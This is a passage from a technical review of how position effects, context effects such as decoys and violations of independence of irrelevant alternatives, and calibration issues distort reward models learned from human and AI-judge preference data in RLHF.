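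The reward model isn't given the order of the responses, so it learns to attribute the extra wins to whatever distinguishes the stronger model's responses, such as their length or formatting. When the drift penalty β is 0.1, a spurious reward margin of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the favored response by about 55 in the optimal policy.

Cai and colleagues worked out when comparison data can separate the effect of position from response quality. The data can't separate them if every comparison puts a weak model's response first and a strong model's second. Showing some pairs in both orders solves the problem, and so does a loop in which A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A. The rewards cancel when the log-odds that the first response wins are added around this loop, so the total is zero if position has no effect and 3b if position adds b to the log-odds of each comparison.

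### Position effects in human preference data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had at least three people compare most pairs of responses, and averaged the three most similar judgments. People preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. Slight preferences account for 3.7 of those points, as one would expect if position influenced close decisions.

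But a small difference in quality would also show up mainly in close calls. The researchers say that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people may remember the later response better. The raters also scored each response for helpfulness, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. These scores don't settle the question, because the raters could see both responses while scoring.

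If position caused the whole gap, b would be roughly −0.13 for evenly matched pairs. Under random order, an effect up to twice that size would shrink small margins by less than 2%. The larger risk in this dataset is that the reward model learned to favor whichever models supplied more of the second responses.

The larger dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has almost no overall lean toward either position. On a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), the average is −0.003 across 40,476 pairs. But programming tasks lean toward Response 1 by 0.128, while all other tasks lean slightly toward Response 2. The programming figure is about six standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers again suggest uneven placement of models or bias among the raters as possible causes.

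Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found a larger tilt in the other direction in *PRIMEAPE*, a set of comparisons in seven languages. Excluding ties, people preferred response A in 58–64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. Model quality could explain this if better models tended to supply response A. The problem is clearer in *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence. The correct answer came second in most of the items people saw, so people who chose the second option were often just answering correctly.

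None of these figures comes from people judging the same pair in both orders, and none covers longer lists, such as the rankings of up to nine responses used to train InstructGPT. The human evidence is consistent with either a small position effect or none.

### Position effects in AI judges

AI judges are easier to test than human raters because researchers can show them the same pair in both orders without the first answer affecting the second. But a changed verdict doesn't prove a position effect. A rater with no position effect who picks the better response 62% of the time will pick different winners in two independent judgments 47% of the time.

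It is more informative to compare how often the first slot wins in both orders with how often the second slot does. Under the additive model, if the two judgments are independent, the first slot wins both e^(2b) times as often as the second slot does, whatever the true margin.

Mikhailov and colleagues showed twelve AI judges each pair of responses in both orders. On average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same. The first slot won both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second slot did in 4.2%. In the rest, the judge called a tie in only one order. The table shows five of the judges. Its last two columns are estimates from the additive model, and the learned margins do not account for ties.

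| Judge | Same verdict | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Estimated b | Learned margin when the true one is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% | −0.2 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | −0.9 | 0.41 |

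Such estimates don't carry over from one task to another. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini compare news summaries in both orders. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 273 cases, and whichever came first both times in 27, which gives a b of about −1.2. The same model favored the first response in PRIMEAPE.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a far stronger bias on the summaries, with 794 double wins for the second slot and one for the first. Its b in the fitted model of Zhang and colleagues is about −4.7. With random order, a reward model trained on the choices of a judge this biased would learn a true margin of 0.5 as about 0.02. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias, with a b of about −0.2.

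Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, gave three LLM judges 27,734 pairs of responses in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. People's choices were split almost evenly between the two positions, but the researchers had shuffled the responses after people judged them, which would have hidden any position effect.

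Models that reason before answering also show position effects. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, moved the correct response between first and second place in four preference datasets. On average, DeepSeek-R1 picked it 70% of the time when it came first and 81% when it came second. The researchers suggest that reasoning models treat earlier text as preliminary thinking and later text as the conclusion. Consistent with this, inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses strengthened the preference for the later one. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a much larger gap, picking the correct response about 55% of the time when it came first and 89% when it came second. The researchers attribute this to training data that the DeepSeek models share.

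Position effects were already familiar when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested PaLM 2 models by showing them each pair of responses in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. Better models have reduced the problem on some tasks but not removed it. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average across eight judges, and 24.4% of the time for the most consistent judge.

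### Longer lists

In a list, position bias can be represented by a separate constant added to the reward for each slot. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found only a small effect when an AI judge ranked five responses. The judge ranked the response in a given slot first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge. This corresponds to a difference of about 0.22 in reward between the best and worst slots.

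Other judges showed much stronger position effects. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked texts by how well they matched a requested style. It ranked the first text it was shown last in 66.7% of lists when the style was humor, but in only 4% of lists in one of the tests that combined humor with persuasiveness.

A judge may show no position bias with two responses but show one with five. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) asked models to pick out their own answer from a set. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no preferred position with two answers but favored the last ones with three or five. In the three models examined in detail, longer answers strengthened any existing position bias. In tests by Wang, Lou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 favored the second of two responses, but its bias reversed on chemistry questions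 with ten options, where it was right 57% of the time when the correct answer came first and 37% when it came last. Developers therefore need to test a judge with the set size and task they plan to use.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the order, as the MT-Bench prompt does. Wang, Lou and colleagues tried this with five models on one preference dataset. Without the instruction, the models averaged 70% accuracy when the correct response came first and 74% when it came second. With it, they averaged 68% and 74%. Asking the models to check themselves for bias widened the gap, to 69% and 78%.

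The table compares other remedies when the true margin is 0.5. Where it gives two values, the first is for b = 0.4 and the second for b = 2. It assumes that a judge's errors in the two orders are independent.

| Remedy | Judgments per pair | Pairs discarded | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize the order | 1 | None | 0.48 / 0.21 |
| Randomize, and estimate b in training | 1 | None | 0.50 / 0.50 |
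| Judge both orders and average | 2 | None | 0.48 / 0.21 |
| Judge both orders and drop inconsistent pairs | 2 | 49% / 77% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Score each response separately | 2, each of one response | Those with equal scores | Depends on the scale |

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results takes twice as many judgments as randomizing the order. It reduces random error but shrinks differences in the learned reward just as much. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which AI judges saw every pair in both orders. In the median run, position determined the judge's choice on 40% of the items, which pulled the measured preferences toward an even split.

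*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting consistent verdicts and recording inconsistent ones as ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives the same result as averaging. Such ties are also weak evidence that two responses are equally good. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) asked a Qwen judge about each pair four times and found 929 even splits. In 905 of them, the judge had chosen whichever response appeared first every time.

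Dropping the inconsistent pairs removes b but doubles the margin from 0.5 to 1. A wins both judgments with probability σ(0.5 + b)σ(0.5 − b), and dividing this by the probability that B wins both gives odds of e^1, whatever b is. The reward model would then predict that raters prefer A 73% of the time, when the true figure is 62%. If the judge makes the same errors in both orders, the margin is exaggerated less, with learned values of 0.60 and 0.88 for the two values of b.

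This filter also discards mostly pairs that are close in quality. With b = 2, it drops 77% of pairs with a true margin of 0.5 but only 27% of those with a margin of 3. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that position bias is strongest when responses are close in quality. The remaining data therefore contain less information about the fine distinctions that matter once most of a policy's answers are good.

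Estimating the position effect b keeps every pair and takes almost no extra work if the developers record the order of the responses. They add b to the margin in the training loss, with the sign set by the order, and leave it out when they use the reward model. This correction assumes that b is constant. In PRIMEAPE, however, the judges' preference for the first response was more than three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness, so a single constant would correct some judgments too much and others too little.

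Scoring each response separately removes any effect of response order. It may also help by giving the judge less to read at once. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI judges agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the response people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second, and the researchers partly blame the difficulty of long prompts. But Bansal and colleagues found that separate scores produce many ties, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of items in the scoring rubric biases AI judges' separate scores.

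A trained reward model normally scores one response at a time, so the order of the candidates can't directly affect its scores. It can still be sensitive to order within a response. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions and on answers that listed several options. Moving the correct option changed the results by 2 to 28%. Removing the part of each model's internal representation that tracked position reduced the effect substantially in three of the five.

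## Anchoring, contrast and decoys: how the other candidates change a judgment

Context effects depend on which other responses appear with a given response, unlike position effects, which depend on where it appears. Researchers test for a context effect by keeping responses A and B the same, adding or changing a third, and checking whether raters' preference between A and B changes.

The table lists five context effects. In the examples, a rater is judging a short, plain answer and a long, detailed one.

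| Effect | What happens | Example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An early response sets the standard for later ones | After a superb first answer, the short one gets a 4 instead of a 5 | OpenAI's labelers changed their standards as its policy changed, but this was not a controlled test |
| Contrast | A weak neighbor makes a response look better | The short answer scores higher next to a wrong one | Research on rating scales |
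| Decoy effect | An option gains when people also see one that it clearly beats | A long answer with mistakes draws raters to the correct long answer | Consumer choice |
| Compromise effect | An option gains when it falls between two extremes | A huge third answer makes the long one look moderate | Consumer choice |
| Similarity effect | A new option takes choices mainly from those it resembles | A second short answer splits the short answer's supporters | Consumer choice, and an AI rater choosing among model responses |

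In the studies covered here, only the similarity effect was tested in a controlled way on language-model responses, and the rater was an AI. Applying the other effects to RLHF requires assuming that people judge long written responses much as they judge consumer products such as beer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, give a compact way to write some of these effects. The value of response j in a set S is its own value plus adjustments for the other responses:

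$$u_j(S) = v_j + \sum_{k} v_j(k) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(k,l) + \dots$$

In the decoy effect, v_j(k) is positive because j is clearly better than k. In the similarity effect, v_j(k) is negative because k resembles j. The compromise effect depends on two other candidates, the extremes k and l, so it appears as a positive v_j(k,l). An ordinary reward model has only the first term, v_j.

### The original decoy experiment

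By 1982, researchers knew that a new product takes sales mainly from similar ones, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Many models of choice allowed for this but kept a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option can never raise the share of people who choose one of the original options.

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed that people violate regularity too. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two attributes. For example, one beer was 80 cents cheaper than another but rated 20 points lower for quality. A possible decoy was a third beer that cost at least as much as the cheap one and rated 10 points lower than it. The cheap beer was clearly better than the decoy, but the expensive beer wasn't, because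 it cost more.

Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, but the decoys affected their other choices. In one comparison, 44% of students chose Car A without a decoy, and 66% chose it with a decoy that it beat. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. Across all the products, the share choosing the option that the decoy was meant to help fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues thought that many students had repeated their earlier choices.

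They suggested several explanations. The low-quality beer widens the range of quality, so a 20-point difference may look smaller. People may also compare every pair and choose the option with the most wins, in which case the decoy gives the cheap beer an extra win.

### Does reward fitting assume IIA?

Context effects distort a learned reward if the fitting method assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and raters' choices violate it. The reward then depends on which candidates the raters saw, even when their opinions of the responses stay the same.

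The standard methods assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under the usual model of how raters pick the best response, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the rewards of A and B, so adding a third response lowers the probability of choosing each by the same proportion. The reward model can't learn how other candidates affect a judgment, because it scores each response separately.

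Other models don't need the assumption. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, designed networks whose score for an item depends on the rest of the set. In one of their examples, *a* ranks above *b* when the third item is *c*, but below *b* when it is *d*.

Such a network doesn't directly provide a reward for policy training, because the policy writes one answer at a time and training requires a score for that answer alone. Developers could fit the context terms and then drop them, as they can with a constant for position. But raters never choose from a set of one, so using the remaining v_j to score a single answer would be an extrapolation.

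### Do raters violate it?

The decoy effect is weaker support for this than its fame suggests. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found no decoy effect in any of 19 studies where people could judge at least one attribute by taste, sight or some other means besides a number. In one study, adding a diluted grape drink lowered the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%. The decoy effect predicts an increase, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance.

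The same researchers then kept the options fixed and changed only the descriptions. The table shows how often people chose the option the decoy was meant to help.

| Choice | Description | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gamble | Chance of winning as a number | 21% | 37% |
| Risky gamble | Chance of winning as part of a wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Television | Picture quality as a number | 33% | 57% |
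| Television | Picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |

In a repeat of the television study with about 4,000 people, the decoy again helped when quality was shown as a number and made no difference when it was shown as a photo.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles reading a language model's answers. They repeated an earlier experiment that described product quality with both numbers and words, and found the decoy effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the numbers and kept the words.

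Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that nobody should expect the effect when other considerations matter more or when people are unlikely to notice that one option beats another. He argued that it is common in well-designed studies, especially when price is an attribute. Even if he is right, ordinary prose is a poor place to look for the effect. A rater might notice that one answer is a damaged copy of another, but independently written answers are rarely related so clearly.

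Asking for scores before a choice might bring back some of the decoy effect. In another television study by Frederick and colleagues, people rated the photos before choosing, and the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. However, a similar study with gambles found no effect.

AI raters don't reliably show the human pattern either. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had language models choose between products described by price and quality. For Flan-T5, adding a decoy raised the target's share by 20 percentage points when the target was the cheaper product, but lowered it by 18 when the target was the more expensive one. Both changes favor the cheaper product, so the third option may have made the model give more weight to price rather than favor whichever product beat the decoy. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the decoy raised the target's share by 24 points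 when the target was the more expensive product and lowered it by 3 when it was the cheaper one. These models are old and the test used products, so the results are weak evidence of how current AI judges compare essays.

The compromise effect would be harder to detect in preference data. Suppose raters shown answers of 100, 300 and 600 words choose the 300-word answer, and raters shown answers of 300, 600 and 1,000 words choose the 600-word one. No fixed reward for length fits both choices. A reward model would learn some average of the two, and the length it rewarded most would depend on which lengths the developers sampled.

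The strongest case against IIA needs no such quirks. It needs only two responses that are nearly the same.

### Two poems and an essay

Suppose a rater shown an essay and a poem chooses each half the time. The developers then add a second, nearly identical poem. The rater still chooses the essay half the time, and each poem a quarter of the time. This is rational, since the new poem gives someone who wants an essay no reason to switch.

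With only the essay and one poem, the fitted margin is log(0.5/0.5), or 0. With both poems, the essay's margin over each is

$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.25} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

The reward model now predicts that the rater would choose the essay over either poem in 67% of pairwise comparisons, although the true figure is still 50%. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, this false margin multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing the essay rather than a given poem by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A third near-identical poem would raise the margin to log 3, or 1.10.

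Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) suggest in *RLHF and IIA* that splitting the rater's answer into pairs might help, but warn that this may have other flaws. Whether it helps depends on what the rater reports. The table gives the margins that unlimited data would produce if raters who want an essay rank it above both poems, raters who want a poem rank both poems above the essay, and all raters order the two poems at random.

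| Rater's task | Fitting method | Essay's margin over each poem |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the essay and one poem | Bradley–Terry | 0 |
| Pick the best of three | Softmax over all three | 0.69 |
| Pick the best of three | Split into pairs | 0.69 |
| Rank all three | Split into pairs | 0 |
| Rank all three | Full likelihood | −0.25 |

Splitting the data into pairs doesn't help when the rater picks only the best response. If the rater chooses the second poem, the data contain no comparison between the essay and the first poem, so half of the essay's losses to each poem are missing and its score is too high. A full ranking includes those losses, but the full likelihood then scores the essay too low, because it counts a last place as two lost picks and a first place as only one win.

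### When the popular answer loses

Duplicates can also reverse a preference. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people like one kind of message, 40% like another, and nobody cares which message of their favorite kind they get. When a set contains two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular messages get 30% of the choices each and the less popular one gets 40%. The fitted reward puts the less popular message ahead by log(4/3), or 0.29. If the set had only one message of each kind, the less popular one would be behind by 0.41.

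In their analysis, when sets are sampled at random from the starting model, the popular kind gets the higher reward only if the share of raters who prefer it is larger than its average share of the responses in sets that contain both kinds. The table shows how large the majority must be when the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time.

| Set size (K) | Supporters needed |
|---|---|
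| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 60% |
| 4 | More than 66% |
| 9 | More than 77% |

A 60% majority is enough for the learned reward to favor the popular kind of answer with pairs, but not with sets of four. In simulations with larger sets, policies trained on enough data almost always wrote the unpopular kind. The simulations weaken the drift penalty as data accumulate, which makes this result more extreme, but the reward is wrong regardless of the penalty. The design works against a policy that already writes what most people want, because its good answers split the votes.

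Xu and colleagues also tested this on model responses to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the rater, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether the set had one response from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5.

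The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs and another on 800 sets of four, then tested both on new pairs. The model trained on pairs picked the preferred response about 70% of the time, while the one trained on sets of four did so less than half the time. This is expected, because in a set of four the GPT-3.5 response gets 30% of the choices and each GPT-4 response gets about 23%, so GPT-3.5 leads by 0.25 in log-odds.

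The result depended on the three-to-one mixture. With two responses from each model, the same preferences would put GPT-4 ahead by 0.85, as in pairs. The published results cover only one prompt, although the researchers say that others gave similar results. A developer who draws sets from several models can avoid this failure by including the same number of responses from each. Balancing samples from one policy is harder, because the developer first has to know which responses raters will treat as interchangeable.

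### Do pairs avoid the problem?

When raters see only two responses at a time, no third response can split the vote or act as a decoy, but contrast can still affect the judgment. If contrast only makes the better response look better and the worse one look worse, raters choose the same winner a little more reliably and the reward model learns a wider margin. If contrast stretches every margin by the same factor, only the scale of the reward changes.

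Contrast distorts ratings more when a neighboring response changes what the rater is looking for. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever considerations stand out. In one of their examples, the same person gave scores of 87 and 54 on separate occasions to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. They point out that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. It might seem more balanced beside a one-sided rant and more evasive beside a frank answer, but the researchers didn't test the effect of neighboring responses.

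Pooling pairs from people who disagree causes a separate problem, even when each person's preferences are fixed. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, simulated five people choosing between colors. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, but red beats green by five votes to none. Across all the pairs, red has seven wins, blue has six and green has two.

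The Bradley–Terry model orders the colors by these totals if the data contain equal numbers of each pair. It puts red ahead of blue by about 0.31, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do. Without green, blue would be ahead by 0.41.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated pairs. The trained policy almost always answered blue when the data included only red and blue, but almost always answered red when they added green, even though the simulated people's preferences between red and blue had not changed. A policy trained to approximate a maximal lottery, the method that works directly from majorities, chose blue both times.

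Green is a decoy for red in the sense of the 1982 experiment. Everyone prefers red to green, but some people prefer green to blue. Counting wins in the pooled data therefore creates a decoy effect that no individual shows. For language models, green might correspond to a clumsy version of one style of answer, which everyone ranks below the good version but some people still prefer to a different style.

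The mix of pairs also matters. In the color example, blue stays ahead if more than half the pairs compare red with blue and the rest are split evenly between the other two comparisons. A developer who adds many weak responses to the dataset could thus change which of two good responses earns the higher reward, without showing three responses together.

Xu and colleagues examined a related problem with pairs in inclusive learning, which uses the policy's own log-probabilities as the reward. If 60% of people prefer one idea to another, this method trains the policy to make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. With 10 wordings of the popular idea and 100 of the unpopular one, the policy would express the popular idea only 13% of the time. The researchers expect this to favor longer answers, which can be worded in more ways. DPO avoids the problem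 with pairs because it measures each response's probability relative to the starting model.

### Do separate scores avoid it?

When a rater sees and scores one response at a time, no other response on the screen can affect the score, but earlier responses may still affect it because the rater remembers them. Huber and colleagues cite rating-scale research in which widening the range of items made people rate the original items closer together.

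As an extreme example, suppose a rater always gives the worst response in a batch a 1 and the best a 7, and scores the others in proportion to their quality between those two. Two responses with qualities of 60 and 80 get scores of 1 and 7. If the batch also contains a response with a quality of 20, they get 5 and 7, so the gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 2.

Shuffling the responses turns some of this bias into noise, but it can't stop raters' standards from drifting when all the responses improve during training, as happened with OpenAI's 1-to-10 scores.

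The same person can give the same exchange very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone scored exactly the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference in these cases was 35 points. One person scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Anchoring on earlier conversations could produce such differences, but so could boredom or having no opinion about a greeting, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

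The same team examined how inconsistent raters affect the final labels, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that amount, although the paper describes the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering.

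There are other reasons to be cautious about filtering out inconsistent raters. In the paper's appendix, which simulates panels of five raters, 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent raters voted, but 11 also flipped when only the less consistent ones did. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It is based on how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones could count as inconsistent. The raters were judging prompts, not comparing responses, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

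### Changing only the question

The wording of the question can also affect which considerations stand out. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing people pairs of paths that a vehicle takes across a grid. They first taught everyone the true reward, which is how the vehicle earns points. One group then answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

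Asking about immediate outcomes made people's choices fit the points earned along each path slightly better. The change was statistically significant, but each group had only nine people. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on the choices. When the researchers fit rewards using the matching model of preference, rewards learned from either question led to near-optimal behavior more often than those learned from the neutral question.

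These wordings may matter less for language models. The questions direct attention either to what happens along a path or to the quality of the decisions, and that distinction largely disappears when the rater judges a single response. A question's effect is also hard to predict. In a follow-up where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the expected outcome. The question instead shifted their choices significantly toward judging the quality of the decisions.

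## Calibration: what a reward difference means

Suppose two reward models score the same response higher in each of 1,000 pairs. The first model's margin is always 0.41, which implies that raters prefer the higher-scoring response 60% of the time. The second model's margin is always 2.94, which implies 95%. If raters choose the higher-scoring response in 700 of the pairs, both models are 70% accurate, but neither is calibrated. The first underestimates the raters' preference by 10 percentage points, and the second overestimates it by 25.

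Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so multiplying every reward by seven changes neither accuracy nor the winner in best-of-N sampling. Policy training, however, depends on the size of the margin. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the first model's margin multiplies the optimal policy's odds of writing the favorite by about 58, and the second's multiplies them by about 6 trillion. Raising β to 0.73 for the second model would undo this difference, but no value of β can fix a reward that exaggerates some margins and understates others.

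### How researchers measure calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. As *RewardUQ* (2026) describes it, researchers group pairs into bins by the preference the model implies, such as 60–70%. In each bin, they compare the average implied preference with how often raters had that preference, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Each pair counts once in each direction, because a 70% preference for A is also a 30% preference for B. The two models above have errors of 0.10 and 0.25.

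A reward model that gives every response the same reward has zero error on this measure, even though its rewards are useless for comparing responses. It implies a 50% preference in every pair, and counting each pair in both directions makes the observed rate exactly 50% too. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that measures based on bins can give a good score to a model that always predicts the average.

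The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the implied probability and the actual choice, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The model that always implies 50% scores 0.25. The underconfident model above scores 0.22, and the overconfident one scores 0.27, worse than the model that always implies 50%. A model that always implied 70% would score 0.21. Even a perfectly calibrated model can't reach zero when raters disagree.

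More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between accuracy and calibration on a reward-model benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that rate responses as bad, normal or good. As accuracy rose from 70% to 81% to 91%, calibration error fell from 27% to 11% to 5%.

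*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a reward model calibrated on one distribution of pairs may not be calibrated on pairs that developers select in another way. For example, a model's reward differences might imply that raters will prefer the higher-scored response 70% of the time on both safety and mathematics pairs, when they actually prefer it 60% of the time on safety and 80% on mathematics. The model would look perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two but be 10 percentage points off on each subject alone.

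### Why one label per pair is too few

Most preference datasets record one choice per pair, or reduce several votes to a single winner. One choice can't show whether 55% or 95% of raters would have made it. Grouping pairs with similar predicted preferences into a bin reveals the average rater preference, but it can hide large errors on individual pairs. If a model's reward differences imply a 70% preference for every pair in a bin, and the true preference is 50% in half of them and 90% in the rest, the bin looks perfectly calibrated because the true average is also 70%.

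A second label per pair can help distinguish these cases. Two independent raters would agree 58% of the time if every pair had a true preference of 70%, but 66% of the time if half the pairs had a preference of 50% and half had 90%. Measuring the preference for one particular pair takes far more labels. If 70% of people prefer A, the share of a four-rater sample that prefers A has a standard error of 23 percentage points. Reducing that error to 5 points takes 84 raters.

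Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, prove that using a small number of raters adds, on average, the same amount to the measured squared error of every model tested on the same data, even a perfect one. Researchers can therefore still compare models, but they can't treat the measured error as the true error. Small panels also exaggerate consensus. If four raters each choose by tossing a coin, the majority will get 69% of the votes on average.

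### Do rankings give an absolute scale?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes listwise models, which learn from whole rankings, as learning an absolute reward scale. This is a mistake, because the Plackett–Luce model ignores a constant shift just as the Bradley–Terry model does. Adding c to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of each term by the same amount:

$$\frac{e^{r_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{r_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{r_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{r_j}} = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

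In the earlier example, responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 had a 49% chance of finishing in that order. The chance is the same with rewards of 102, 101 and 100, because it depends only on the differences between rewards. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states the same property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) accurately describes rankings as capturing relative margins, since rankings constrain these differences, but choices between two responses constrain them too.

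*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows the missing zero point in a trained model. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on choices, and its rewards on a benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. A response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. Their model trained on scores mostly stayed between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). They call this second model "calibrated", meaning that its scores stay in a meaningful range. That doesn't guarantee that it predicts how often raters choose each response.

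Policy training doesn't need a zero point, since a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels out. Developers need one if they want to keep only training examples above some quality threshold, or to decide whether the best available answer is good enough to show a user. Scoring each response separately provides a zero point, to the extent that raters agree on what a 3 means. Developers can also include a reference response for each prompt and fix its reward at zero. Every other reward is then the log-odds that a rater prefers that response to the reference, although a weak reference makes mediocre answers look good.

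Comparing responses across prompts puts the rewards for all prompts on one scale. The rewards are still determined only up to a single constant, so they show which prompt got the better answer but not whether either answer was good. Wang and colleagues collected another kind of absolute judgment by letting raters mark both responses as invalid. They excluded those judgments from the training data because the Bradley–Terry loss cannot use them.

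### What stretches and shrinks the scale

Developers can change the learned margin without changing any rater's opinion. The table shows the margin a reward model would learn from unlimited data for two responses whose true margin is 1.

| Labels used for training | Learned margin | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|
| One accurate label per judgment | 1.00 | 73% |
| 10% of labels swapped at random | 0.78 | 68% |
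| 20% of labels swapped at random | 0.57 | 64% |
| Majority vote of three raters | 1.53 | 82% |
| Only pairs on which three raters agree | 3.00 | 95% |

Random mistakes shrink large margins the most. With 10% of labels swapped, a true margin of 3 falls to 1.83. No learned margin can exceed 2.2, because raters appear to choose even an obviously better response only 90% of the time. Position effects flatten the reward in a similar way.

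Majority votes and filters for agreement inflate reward differences. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This probably removed many mistakes, but it also removed evidence that some preferences were close. Choosing the best and worst responses from a large pool inflates the differences further, because the scale of the reward depends on the pool size.

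Extreme preferences also make the reward fragile. Katkuri and colleagues describe a result by Xu and Kankanhalli that small changes in nearly certain preferences can cause disproportionate changes in the other preferences a model predicts. Suppose raters prefer both A and C to B 98% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that they are evenly split between A and C. If the figure for A rises to 99%, the model implies that 67% prefer A to C. Distinguishing 98% from 99% takes hundreds of labels. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that the Plackett–Luce model is also sensitive to such changes, but less so.

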